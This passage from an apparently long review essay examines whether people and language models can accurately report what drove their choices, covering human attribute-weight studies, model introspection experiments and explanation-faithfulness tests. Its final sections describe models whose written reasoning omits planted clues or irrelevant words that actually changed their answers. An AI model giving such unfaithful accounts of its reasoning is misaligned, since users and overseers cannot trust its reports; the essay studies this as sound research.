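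That interpretation is reasonable, but a mixture of people could also produce an average of 65%. If about a third of those who said they ignored salt really did, and the rest gave it full weight, the average would be about the same. About a third of the reports would then be correct and the rest badly wrong. The figure for people who rarely looked is also less certain, because only six participants met that definition for any attribute. A model that gave these unviewed attributes no weight fitted the choices almost as well.

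The timing of the question is another problem, because people had to give one answer for all 12 cards, though 35 of the 40 had looked fewer than twice at some attribute on at least one card. *Lost in the crowd?* (Spinks and Mortimer, 2016), a study of choices between conventional and complementary medicine, found that most people did not process the information consistently from one choice to the next, and that people skipped more attributes when the choices were more complex. If someone considers the price on six cards and skips it on the other six, neither "I used it" nor "I ignored it" is a good description.

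Asking after every choice would solve this problem, but Van Loo, Nayga and colleagues (2017), in *Using Eye-Tracking to Account for Attribute Non-Attendance in Choice Experiments*, point out that it would also show people what the researcher was interested in. People might then look at attributes they would otherwise have skipped, or they might tire of the repeated questions and answer carelessly. Van Loo and colleagues add that some people may give whichever answer sounds more respectable.

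### Looking and being influenced

Even if people's statements are unreliable, eye tracking is not a sure guide to what information they used. In the traffic-light experiment, people fixated on sugar nearly twice as often as on saturated fat, but the model that best explained their choices gave the four nutrients the same average weight. People also cared more about avoiding red than about getting green, but showed no tendency to look at red more than green once the researchers allowed for how often each colour appeared.

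Studies of nutrition labels show how hard it is to tell from how long people look at information whether it influenced them. Graham and Jeffery found that people spent longer on the labels of foods they decided to buy. They had predicted this because a shopper who rejects a food for its price or picture has no need to read on. The labels may have persuaded people to buy, but the decision may instead have determined how long they looked. *An Objective Measure of Nutrition Facts Panel Usage and Nutrient Quality* reports that, among 202 people, those who looked at labels longer did not choose significantly more nutritious food. Some of them may still have used the labels, for example to find the food with the least salt, which an overall nutrition score could easily miss.

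Van Loo and colleagues asked 81 American coffee buyers to make eight choices, each between two packages of coffee or neither. The packages differed in price and in which of four environmental or ethical labels they carried. Price affected choices even when the eye tracker had recorded no fixation on it, though usually less than when people had looked at it. The Fair Trade label had no detectable effect on choices when people had not looked at it.

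The buyers may have read the price from the corner of their eye, or the eye tracker may have missed a glance. The results also depend on how researchers define looking. When Van Loo and colleagues required two fixations, 41% to 56% of participants, depending on which of the four labels was measured, counted as having ignored the label in most of their choices. When one fixation was enough, 12% to 23% did. A buyer who says "I went by the price" could therefore be right about her reason even if the eye tracker recorded no look at the price.

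## People asked how much each feature counted in their choice

To check a coffee buyer's claim that "I went by the price," a researcher needs to know how much the price counted in her choices compared with everything else on the package, which an eye tracker cannot measure. Morris and colleagues worked out how much each feature counted when several hundred Americans chose homes and films. The participants' reports about their choices were often accurate, and more accurate than the guesses of paid outsiders who had seen every choice. These results conflict less than they appear to with those of a study of parents choosing schools, because the two teams scored the reports very differently.

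### Recovering weights from choices

Suppose a woman makes two choices between homes that differ only in size and kitchen quality. Each feature is scored from 0 for the worst on offer to 1 for the best.

| The larger home's lead in size | The other home's lead in kitchen quality | She chooses | So size counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | The larger home | more than 1.5 times as much as the kitchen |
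| 0.3 | 0.6 | The better kitchen | less than twice as much as the kitchen |

Each choice alone sets only one limit, but together they put the weight of size between 1.5 and 2 times the weight of the kitchen. More choices would narrow the range.

Real people are less consistent, so researchers treat each choice as a matter of probability:

probability of choosing home A = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

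The value of a home is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by its weight. e is about 2.718, and β describes how reliably the person picks the home with the higher value. If β is 10, weights of 0.7 for size and 0.4 for the kitchen give a 34% chance that the person makes both choices in the table. Swapping the weights lowers the chance to 7%. The computer favours the weights that make the person's actual choices most likely.

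Morris and colleagues also allowed for three shortcuts. Some people go by a single feature. Some count every feature they care about equally. Others note which home is better on each feature but ignore by how much, so a slightly larger home gets as much credit as a far larger one. This last shortcut can be combined with either of the others, which makes six possible methods, including weighing every feature fully, which only 40% of participants seemed to do. When the researchers tested their program on artificial choosers, it recovered the weights almost perfectly and identified the right shortcuts for more than 80–90% of them.

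Fitted weights describe a person's behaviour and need not correspond to anything in the person's head. *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, the plan for a study of doctors, makes the same point. Researchers vary the facts in a series of short patient descriptions and calculate how much each fact sways a doctor's judgment. The resulting equation can predict the judgments without showing what the doctor was thinking. So when a doctor's own account disagrees with the equation, she may be wrong about herself, or the equation may describe her badly.

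### A hundred homes and a hundred films

In two of the experiments by Morris and colleagues, people chose between imaginary homes to rent. In another, participants chose between real films described by ratings of features such as plot, dialogue and cinematography, and at the end they had to watch the trailer of one film they had picked. Each pair appeared as a table of nine features, and participants had to wait seven seconds before choosing. The instructions told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't say they would be asked about it later.

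After 100 choices, participants rated how much they had cared about each feature, ticked the features they had cared about at all, and picked the one they had used most. They also read a description of each shortcut and said how well it fitted what they had done.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 237 | 251 | 235 |
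| Average correlation of reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single feature | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| The same, for each person's top three features only | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Right about all three shortcuts (chance: 17%) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half of the people choosing homes used a single feature. They could get a perfect correlation by naming it, and most did. The averages for everyone else are only slightly lower, so these easy cases do not explain the result. Participants were less accurate about films, perhaps because films with a good plot often have good dialogue too, which makes it harder to tell which of the two mattered.

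The scoring was generous to people whose choices suggested that they had used a single feature. For them, the researchers relied mainly on the answer about which feature they had used most, and largely disregarded their ratings of the other eight. A woman who chose entirely by size but believed she had weighed everything could therefore get a high score for her weights, as long as she ranked size first. Her mistake would still count against her in the questions about shortcuts. Morris and colleagues report similar results with other ways of scoring.

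People did much worse on those questions. Those who had used a shortcut were about twice as likely to report using it as those who had not, but more than half of participants got at least one of the three wrong. Some of these errors may come from the fitted model, since real people's choices are messier than those of artificial choosers. Still, many people seem to have known which features mattered to them without knowing how they had combined those features.

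Individual scores also varied widely around the averages, from near perfect to worse than chance. With only nine features, some of that spread is noise. Morris and colleagues looked for traits that might explain the rest, including reasoning ability, attention, experience of choosing homes or films, and how introspective people considered themselves. None reliably predicted accuracy, so a person's confidence in their own insight is a poor reason to believe their account.

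### Outsiders who saw every choice

To test how much an outsider could infer from someone's choices, Morris and colleagues matched each paid observer with an earlier participant. For every pair of homes or films, the observer studied both options for seven seconds, learned which one the participant had chosen, and clicked on it. The observer then answered the same questions about the participant's choices.

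The observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which is 0.17 and 0.25 lower than the participants'. Participants were also 24–35% more likely than observers to identify the correct method, a difference of roughly 7 to 12 percentage points.

This gap is evidence of introspective access by Nisbett and Wilson's standard, since the observers had seen the same choices and presumably shared the same general beliefs. The observers earned a bonus for accuracy, so laziness is a less likely explanation, though watching someone else choose may still be duller than choosing. For homes, however, the observers came fairly close to the participants' score, so a reporter who scores 0.6 on a task like this may have no introspective access.

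The participants may instead have relied on private theories about themselves, or on memories such as having turned down several small flats. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. Observers who resembled their participant in traits such as age and background were also no better at guessing her weights, although people who share those traits can have very different theories about themselves.

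A participant asked how much she had cared about the kitchen might also answer by considering how much she cares about kitchens now. Her answer will usually be right, since her tastes are unlikely to have changed in a quarter of an hour. An observer cannot consult her tastes in this way. This would be real self-knowledge, but of what Nisbett and Wilson call "content" rather than of the process that led to her choices.

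To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to change how people choose in a way those people could not predict. Morris and colleagues suggest subtle visual cues, which other researchers have used to shift the influence of particular features. If people could report the shift, their memories of past choices and their theories about themselves would not explain that ability. Morris and colleagues also suggest guiding people to attend to their decisions as they make them. If that improved their reports but not their inferences, it would be further evidence of introspection.

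#### What experts expected

Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, including 54 faculty members, and asked them to predict the results. Their average prediction for the correlation was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody went higher. Senior faculty were furthest off, averaging 0.32. The experts may not have expected so many people to use a single feature, but their prediction was also far below the correlations of 0.75 and 0.82 among people who used more than one. But their average guess for how many people would be right about all three shortcuts was 36%, almost exactly the true figure.

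The prediction of 0.44 shows how pessimistic experts had become about people's knowledge of their own reasons, but broader evidence is less discouraging. In *Thinking About Thinking*, Evans Cameron (2026) reviewed 108 studies because officials who decide refugee claims often assume that people can explain their own thinking. She found that people are rarely completely unaware of how they make decisions, which is a much weaker claim than that they can describe the process accurately.

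### Parents choosing schools

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, tested whether parents know what matters to them, an assumption behind American policies that let families choose a school. In one of their four experiments, 202 parents of teenagers made 14 choices, each among three imaginary schools. The schools differed on seven features, such as graduation rate, test results and ratings by other parents. Afterwards, the parents rated the importance of each feature from 1 to 9 and said what percentage of their decisions had depended on it.

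On average, the parents' importance ratings had a correlation of 0.39 with the weights fitted to their choices, and their stated percentages had a correlation of 0.54. In 16% of the choices, the stated percentages would have led to a different school from the fitted weights. The other three experiments, which included people without children, gave similar results.

Cash and Oppenheimer's conclusion that parents lack the self-knowledge they need to choose schools well seems too harsh. To test what perfect self-knowledge would score, they simulated parents who always chose according to the stated percentages. Even these parents scored only 0.77, because the method cannot recover weights exactly. The simulated parents also made no mistakes, so a real parent who knew her own priorities perfectly but sometimes misread a number or lost interest would score even lower.

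Two unrelated sets of weights would disagree about 67% of the time when there are three schools to choose from, compared with the 16% found here. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, used the same method with 825 people choosing homes, jobs, colleges or romantic partners. Stated and fitted weights led to different choices 14–17% of the time, compared with 6–7% for simulated people with perfect self-knowledge. The average correlations between the two sets of weights were 0.48 to 0.51, compared with 0.59 to 0.65 for the simulated people, and the difference was statistically significant only for homes. People in these experiments fell short of perfect self-knowledge, but not by much.

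Another experiment in the same paper suggests that stated and fitted weights differ partly because the fitted weights are unreliable. In it, 239 people chose between homes, then repeated the task with new homes a day or two later. The weights they stated, as percentages, were fairly stable, with an average correlation of 0.76 between the two sessions. The weights fitted to their choices were much less stable, at 0.47, mainly because people applied their preferences inconsistently. Stated weights from the first session predicted 82% of the choices in the second, almost as many as the 84% predicted by weights fitted to the first session's choices. The stated weights may have predicted well partly because nearly everyone shares some tastes, and nobody tested how well a stranger's guesses would have predicted the same choices.

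#### Two ways of keeping score

The parents' 0.39 or 0.54 and the 0.80 for homes measure different things, so they don't show that people know half as much about one kind of choice as about the other. Morris and colleagues test whether the features that each person says mattered more to her did matter more in her choices. Cash and Oppenheimer compare people on one feature at a time, testing whether those who say they gave it a lot of weight gave it more than others did.

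Suppose every parent gives about 40% of the weight to the graduation rate and 5% to other parents' ratings, and accurately reports those weights. Each parent would look very well informed under Morris and colleagues' scoring method. The parents would show almost no self-knowledge if they were scored feature by feature, because they hardly differ from one another. General knowledge about schools helps a lot with the first score but very little with the second, so 0.54 is more impressive than it looks.

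The feature-by-feature score also falls when people use a rating scale differently from one another. One parent's 9 may mean the same as another's 7, which could help explain why the importance ratings did worse than the percentages, though that difference might also be due to chance. The treatment of percentages matters too. *Evaluating Metacognition in Subjective, Multi-attribute Choice* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2023), an early poster, gave correlations of 0.65 and 0.68 for the people who chose homes twice. The later paper gives 0.54 and 0.53 for the same people, after an adjustment for percentages having to add up to 100.

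One result from the school experiments does look like a failure of self-knowledge. Some participants also saw an overall grade for each school, from A+ to F, from an invented ratings website. Depending on the version of the experiment, the grade carried 12–17% of the weight in their choices on average, but they estimated 6–12%. People may not realise how much they rely on a summary, or may not like to admit it. The method exaggerates the gap somewhat, because it inflates very small weights and almost never produces a zero, even for someone who ignored the grade.

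### Why people did better than in the stocking experiment

Morris and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the idea that people are strangers to themselves, but the results do not show that the shoppers in 1977 should have recognised the effect of position. The researchers asked only about features that participants could see in a table. They put the two homes in random order and excluded anyone who chose the same side more than 80% of the time. This sensibly removed people who were clicking without reading, but it also removed anyone with a very strong preference for the right. The researchers did not ask the remaining participants whether position had mattered. The experiment therefore tested whether people know which of the listed features swayed them, whereas the shoppers had to recognise an influence that nobody had mentioned.

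A question to an AI system can be of either kind. If a user pastes in a table comparing five laptops and asks how much each specification counted in the recommendation, she is in much the same position as the researchers who asked about kitchens and traffic. But the order of the laptops, or her remark that she likes a certain brand, might also have swayed the recommendation, and a question about specifications gives the system no reason to mention either. With a long contract or a medical history, there may be no agreed list of features.

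People's reports can be inaccurate even when the features are set out in a table. In another of Cash and Oppenheimer's experiments, 220 people chose between pop songs described by features such as tempo, length and "danceability". The average correlation between stated and fitted weights was 0.39, the lowest of the five topics in that paper. People may find it easier to say how much they care about a short commute than about a danceability score of 7, since few have ever chosen a song by such a score.

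The number of choices probably also mattered. A shopper who picks one pair of stockings has no chance to settle on a rule. By her sixtieth pair of homes, someone may well have decided to go by size and ignore the rest, and she can then report that rule because she remembers adopting it. Cash and Oppenheimer object to long series for this reason, arguing that the hundred or more judgments in studies by Paul Slovic and others around 1970 tired people and pushed them towards relying on a single feature, which they might not do in ordinary life. The homes experiments fit this objection, but only 15% of people used a single feature for films, after just as many choices.

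Most users ask an AI system about a single answer. As the example of size and kitchens shows, one answer only loosely limits how much each feature could have counted. If a system has ranked 200 job applicants in the same conversation, both the system and the user can reread the decisions and work out what they have in common.

Participants in the homes and films experiments also knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they were choosing. This may have made their reports much more accurate, but Morris and colleagues had no comparison group without the instruction. Cash and Oppenheimer suggest testing whether people are more accurate when warned that questions will follow. Few users put such a warning at the top of a request to a language model, and it is unclear whether doing so would improve the model's report or only lengthen it.

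Of the conditions in these experiments, the one users most often reproduce is asking soon after the choice, because they tend to ask for reasons in their next message. It is unclear how much this helped the human participants, who answered soon after their last choice but were asked about a series that had lasted at least 12 minutes. According to Ericsson and Simon's theory, people should find such questions hard. The participants' success suggests that they remembered a fairly stable policy, so they did not need to recall individual choices.

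Better models of choice also contributed, but they cannot be the whole explanation, since Cash and Oppenheimer also used modern methods and found more modest agreement. Better models help researchers check a report but don't help the person giving it. Someone who asks a chatbot how much battery life counted in its choice of laptop, and is told 30%, normally has no way to check that figure unless she changes the battery life and asks for the recommendation again.

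## Language models asked how much each feature counted

Researchers can test how well a language model reports its attribute weights by first giving it preferences they have chosen. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The models described their new preferences fairly accurately, and more accurately after practice. Plunkett and colleagues suggest that the trained models do about as well as people, but the models' scores and the people's scores measure different things.

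### Teaching a model Macbeth's taste in condos

The researchers invented 100 choosers with names such as Macbeth and Thor, and gave each one a single kind of decision. Macbeth chose between condos and Thor between refrigerators. A chooser's two options always differed on the same five features, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos. For each chooser, a computer drew five random weights between −100 and 100, with a negative weight meaning that the chooser prefers less of the feature. The chooser then took the option with the higher value, again the sum of its scores multiplied by their weights. Scores run from 0 for the lowest level of a feature to 1 for the highest, regardless of which the chooser prefers. Suppose Macbeth's weights are −80 for floor area and 30 for ceiling height, and two condos are otherwise identical. A condo that scores 0.9 on both features is worth −72 + 27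 = −45. One that scores 0.2 for area and 0.3 for height is worth −16 + 9 = −7, so Macbeth takes the smaller condo.

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 50 choices by each chooser, or 5,000 in all. The examples showed the options and the choice but never the weights. Each model then made 50 new choices for each chooser, each in a separate conversation, and the researchers fitted weights to these choices. The fitted weights correlated with the random ones at 0.84 and 0.87, so the models had learned most of what could be learned from the examples.

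Finally, in a fresh conversation, the researchers showed the model two options and asked how heavily it had weighted each feature, on a scale from −100 to 100, without stating its decision. They did this ten times for each chooser and averaged the answers.

Common sense can't help a model guess random weights, since Macbeth is as likely to dislike high ceilings as to like them, and in a fresh conversation the model has no earlier choices to reread. But the models did not learn the weights perfectly. If some of their ordinary preferences still affected their choices, common sense could help them guess the effect of those preferences. Plunkett and colleagues therefore asked the original models, without the fine-tuning, the same questions and compared the answers with the fine-tuned models' weights.

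| Correlation of reported and fitted weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, guessed by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Random weights, after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Random weights, after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights nobody trained in, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Weights nobody trained in, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

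The original models could barely guess the weights, so the fine-tuned models must have learned to report them from examples that contained only choices.

### What practice at reporting may teach

For the third row of the table, the researchers showed each model the correct weights for 50 of the choosers and tested it on the other 50. They then swapped the two halves and averaged the results. The model could not have memorised the answers, because it had never seen the weights of the choosers it was tested on.

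The last two rows cover 100 new choosers who did not appear in the example choices. To pick a cereal for Jean Valjean, for instance, the model must rely on its own idea of what he would like. Training the models to report random weights also improved their reports about these untaught preferences, which suggests that the models had learned something general.

The models may only have learned how to use the scale. The question is how "heavily" the model weighted each feature, with no explanation of what a negative number means. A model might give noise a weight of 80 because noise counted heavily against a hotel, and the scoring would treat this as a liking for noise. Examples of correct answers could teach the convention, which would raise the correlation without any gain in self-knowledge. Rescoring the reports without their plus and minus signs would help show how much of the improvement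 came from this.

The scores for untaught preferences also lack an observer baseline. Using common sense, another model might be equally good at guessing what Jean Valjean wants from a cereal, though it could not guess Macbeth's random weights that way.

### Comparing 0.74 with 0.80

Plunkett and colleagues give 0.80 as the highest correlation found between people's reported and true weights, and describe the trained models' scores as similar. That figure comes from one of the two homes experiments by Morris and colleagues, and Adam Morris co-wrote both papers. But the other homes experiment gave 0.86 and the film experiment gave 0.57, so the models could be below or above the human standard depending on which experiment we choose.

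| | People choosing homes | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Features in each choice | Nine | Five |
| How the researchers calculated the score | One correlation per person, then the average | One correlation across 500 features from 100 choosers |
| Practice with correct reports | None | Correct weights for 50 choosers |
| Who supplied the comparison | Paid observers who saw all 100 choices | The original model, which saw none |
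| Score of the comparison | About 0.63 | 0.10 and −0.01 |

Pooling all 500 features can raise or lower the score. If a model used larger numbers for Macbeth than for Thor, its pooled correlation would fall, even if it described the relative importance of each chooser's features perfectly. Calculating a correlation for each chooser and then averaging them, as Morris and colleagues did for each person, would not be affected by this difference in scale.

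The random weights have a larger effect on what the score means, because they let a reporter score well just by knowing whether a chooser likes or dislikes each feature. A reporter could answer only +50 for "likes more of it" and −50 for "likes less of it". If the true weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, that reporter would score about 0.87 by always getting the direction right, without knowing how strong any preference is. Getting the direction right 81% of the time would give 0.54, and 93% would give 0.74. People who choose homes gain little from knowing the direction, since almost everyone prefers a good kitchen to a bad one. To score 0.80, they have to know which features mattered more. The models' scores do not show that the models know which features mattered more.

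Another difference is that the models scored 0.74 and 0.75 after seeing many correct reports, whereas the people had seen none. The scores of 0.54 and 0.50 are a closer match in this respect, and 0.46 and 0.40 are closer still, because the people also reported preferences that no experimenter had given them. However, these lower scores may understate the models' ability if the models misunderstood negative numbers.

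Comparing how far each group beat its baseline would also be a mistake. The human observers had studied every choice, and an observer who had studied the fine-tuned model's choices would surely score far above 0.10. Even someone who knew only the random weights used in training would have scored 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, describing both models better than they described themselves.

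A matched comparison would give people and models the same options, number of choices and question, and would score each chooser separately. Both groups would practise with correct reports, or neither would. A different model could provide the observer baseline by reading all of the first model's choices and then stating the weights. The comparison would also need simulated choosers with perfect self-knowledge, like those Cash and Oppenheimer used for people.

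People could also take the test with random weights. They would predict Macbeth's choices, learn after each one whether they were right, and say the next day how much weight he gave each feature, without seeing the choices again. This would be a strange test of self-knowledge, since the tastes are Macbeth's. The same objection applies to the models, because they answer questions about a character they have learned to imitate.

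### Remembering a preference or monitoring a decision

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that their models introspect. They say that fine-tuning the models on choices may also have disposed them to describe those choices correctly without introspecting. *Can LLMs Introspect?* describes their experiment as the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind but raises the same doubt, since the model may only be recalling a stored fact, such as that Macbeth likes small condos.

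Such a fact could mislead us about a decision that departs from the usual pattern, just as a shopper's knowledge of her own habits could. Plunkett and colleagues' experiment cannot detect this because, as *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out, it tests knowledge of stable traits, not of how the model reached a particular decision. The article also warns that fine-tuning may install a new mechanism for the task, in which case we can learn little from the results about models without this training.

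The results also do not show that the model has information about itself that an outsider could not obtain. Anyone who can collect enough of its choices can estimate the weights from them, as Plunkett and colleagues did. This matters under the strict definition of introspection proposed by Song, Lederman and colleagues, which excludes anything an outsider could work out as reliably and with as little effort.

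The experiment may already have produced the data for a better test. Both models learned from the same 5,000 choices, but presumably with different errors. If GPT-4o has access to its own preferences, its reports should match its own fitted weights better than they match GPT-4o-mini's. If its reports match both equally well, they probably reflect what both models learned from the examples rather than how either model decides.

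### Looking inside accurate and inaccurate reporters

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can study which layers matter for a task. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, did this to look for differences between models that accurately report how much each feature counted in their choices and models that do not. They repeated the training on choices with Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, and gave the models no practice at reporting.

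Qwen3 models of every size learned to choose correctly, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, showed signs of learning to report the random weights. Two smaller models scored below zero, which means they tended to describe their preferences the wrong way round. Atkinson and colleagues cannot fully explain this.

With better training settings, the largest model learned to choose by the random weights before it learned to report its own weights accurately. After 1,000 training steps, its fitted weights had a correlation of 0.82 with the random ones, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with the fitted weights. After 3,000 steps, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The 0.83 is an average of separate correlations for each chooser, so it was calculated more like the human figure of 0.80. But it is still a score for five random weights, and the researchers had selected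 the training settings partly because they produced accurate reports.

The early version's poor score also depended on having to answer without reasoning in writing first. When Atkinson and colleagues let the model do so, its reports stayed comparatively accurate throughout training, but they tested only one training run this way. Perhaps the model imagined a few choices and inferred the weights from them, as an outside observer could from its behaviour.

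The researchers then disabled the effects of training in successive layers. The accurate version depended on layers five or six places earlier than the inaccurate one did. The researchers suspect that a preference has to be stored early enough for the model to put it into words using mechanisms it already has. An experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model supports this. When they trained all 40 layers, the model could not report its weights accurately. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20, its reports were much better, and training only later layers did not help.

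Atkinson and colleagues also wanted to recognise accurate reporters without checking their reports. They built 32 pairs of models and trained each pair on one new chooser. One model in each pair started from the accurate version and the other from the inaccurate one. They estimated how much each part of the newly trained material contributed to the model's choices, did the same for its reports, and measured how similar the two patterns were. Identical patterns would score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. The average was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones.

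In a further test, they switched on only the parts of a model that mattered most for one task, then gave it the other task. Models that reported accurately needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts as inaccurate ones to recover the same share of their normal behaviour. This is good evidence that the accurate models' choices and reports used much of the same stored information.

The evidence for similarity as a general test of accurate reports is weaker. All the accurate reporters came from one earlier model and all the inaccurate ones from another, so the 32 pairs are not 32 independent comparisons. The similarity may partly reflect how long the starting model had trained. When Atkinson and colleagues compared 100 choosers within a single model, similarity correlated with accuracy at only 0.20, with a margin of error that reached almost to zero. The two groups of models also overlapped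 in similarity, so the method cannot reliably classify an individual model. Some accurate reporters had low similarity, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", like Bortolotti's shopper who is right by accident.

These results are evidence against the idea that an accurate model usually stores one thing that drives its choices and a separate description that happens to be true. But they don't show that the model monitors anything, because a single stored preference could produce both the choice and the report. Atkinson and colleagues count a report as introspection if it is accurate and comes from the process it describes. *Can LLMs Introspect?* also requires the model to represent its own processing as such. It gives the example of a simple rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity gets too large. The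 output could be reliably true and have the right cause, but few people would call the rule introspective.

### Comparing a model with its near twin

Models do not necessarily have special access to the information that guides their output. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models, without fine-tuning them, on pairs of sentences, such as a grammatical sentence and a faulty version of it. A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, so the researchers could measure directly which of the two it favoured. They also asked each model questions such as which sentence was better English.

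Song and colleagues used an unusually demanding observer baseline for some models, comparing each with a near twin that its developers had trained from a different random starting point but otherwise identically. If a model has access to its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match its twin's. The researchers found no such advantage, either for grammar or in a second experiment on which word should come next. In the grammar experiment, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, although both usually favored the right sentence.

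The result does not contradict Plunkett and colleagues, because a question about good English is not about the model itself, and a model can properly answer it from what it has read about grammar. Song and colleagues also accept that larger commercial models might do better. But comparing nearly identical models, as they did, would improve the experiments on feature weights, where a second copy of the model could learn the same choices from a different random start.

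### Newer models without special training

The versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in the original experiment date from July and August 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about the systems people use in late 2026. Atkinson and colleagues also tried Google's newer Gemma-4 models. Of 15 training runs, only some of those with the larger, 31-billion-parameter model produced both good choices and accurate reports. As in the original experiment, these models had learned random preferences, whereas most users want to know about a model's ordinary decisions.

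Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, studied such decisions without fine-tuning the models. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and two open models, none of them among the largest commercial models of 2026, each with and without extended reasoning. The models chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software, each with four features rated low, medium or high. Each option was better than the other on at least one feature. The model had to name its choice and the most important feature, as in "A. Safety."

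Freedman and Toni fitted weights to the choices in 400 problems and used them to predict the choices in another 100. The predictions were right 80% of the time, so the models chose fairly consistently. For each new problem, they also calculated which feature most favoured the predicted choice. The model named that feature 61% of the time. The rate ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano on software without extended reasoning to 85% for GPT-5-mini on policies with extended reasoning.

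Even a perfectly truthful model could not have scored 100%, because when the fitted weights predict the wrong option, the feature they single out favours the option the model rejected. The highest realistic score is therefore about 80%. Guessing would also score well. If low, medium and high ratings were equally common, each option would lead on exactly one feature in about a quarter of the problems, and in those anyone who knew the choice could name the feature that favoured it. By a rough calculation, an observer who picked at random among the features favouring the chosen option would agree with the fitted weights about half the time. The models were only about a third of the way from that score to the ceiling.

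Freedman and Toni also replaced one drug feature with something irrelevant, such as the thickness of the border on the label. The models named the irrelevant feature in at most 0.3% of cases. This is weak evidence that the models have access to their reasons, because any observer would also dismiss such a feature.

In another test, each model rated how decisive every feature was, in a new conversation and without making a choice. The top-rated feature matched the top feature by fitted weight 61% of the time, the same rate as when the model explained a choice it was making. The explanations could therefore have been produced without drawing on anything specific to that choice. Giving the same rating task to a different model would show whether its ratings match the original model's fitted weights as often.

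## Language models asked which parts of their input they used

The options in Freedman and Toni's study came with four labelled features, so the researchers knew what to ask about. Users often give a model inputs without labelled features, such as a contract, an email or a photograph. Researchers can still check the model's explanation of its answer by changing or removing one part of the input and running the model again. A faithful explanation should cite that part as a reason if and only if the answer changes.

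### Scoring influence and mention

In a hypothetical example, a model decides whether to pass customers' emails to a manager and explains each decision. An experimenter adds one word to each of eight emails and compares the model's decisions with and without the added word.

| Word added (invented) | Changed the decision | Appears in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "urgently" | Yes | Yes |
| "repeatedly" | Yes | Yes |
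| "publicly" | Yes | Yes |
| "yesterday" | Yes | No |
| "angrily" | No | Yes |
| "online" | No | No |
| "kindly" | No | No |
| "recently" | No | No |

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, score such results by the correlation between influence and mention. When both are yes-or-no facts, the formula is:

score = (a × d − b × c) / √((a + b) × (c + d) × (a + c) × (b + d))

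Here a is the number of words that changed the decision and appear in the explanation, and b is the number that changed the decision but do not appear. The number that appear but did not change the decision is c, and the number that did neither is d. In the example, a and d are 3 while b and c are 1, so the score is (9 − 1) / √(4 × 4 × 4 × 4) = 0.5.

A model that mentions every word gets a score of zero. In that case, a and c are both 4 and b and d are both 0, so the top and bottom of the formula are both zero. The score is strictly undefined, but researchers treat it as zero because the explanations don't distinguish the words that mattered from the ones that didn't. An older test measured only the hit rate, so a model could get a perfect score by repeating its whole input, as Siegel and colleagues point out.

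The correlation also depends on how often the edits change the answer. The invented model has a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 25%. If it kept those rates over 400 emails, but only 40 of the added words changed its decision, its correlation would fall from 0.50 to 0.33, while its balanced accuracy would stay at 0.75. Random words seldom change a model's answer, and two studies whose edits change answers at different rates can report different correlations for equally good explanations.

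Counting mentions is a crude way to judge an explanation, because a model that calls a word irrelevant has still mentioned it. Some omissions are clear, though. Siegel and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-72B whether a description of a street scene implied that an older man was outdoors. The man was sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building. When the researchers added the word "greyish" to describe the building, the model's probability of answering "yes" rose from 0.2% to 94%. Its explanation left out "greyish" and said that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, which was equally true before the change. An outside observer would have been unlikely to guess the real cause either. Across 75 models, larger ones generally scored better.

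Besides editing the input, researchers can find out what a model used by examining attention weights (how strongly the model's calculations draw on each word) or gradients (how sensitive the answer is to tiny changes in a word's internal representation). The results of either method can differ from those of deleting words.

### Clues that change the answer

Researchers plant a clue that points to a particular answer because this changes a model's answers more often than random words do. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with older models such as GPT-3.5, which tended to produce arguments for the suggested answer that left out the clue.

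Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, repeated the test with reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. They added clues such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D" to multiple-choice questions and kept only the cases where the model switched to the suggested answer. Another model then judged whether the written reasoning described the clue's effect, which required more than repeating the professor's opinion.

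| Clue | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.0 reasoning model | Qwen reasoning model | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 59% | 68% | 47% | 13% |
| A black square beside the suggested answer, as in earlier examples | 25% | 35% | 17% | 3% |
| A long argument for the suggested answer | 34% | 47% | 16% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as if the model had already given it | 6% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

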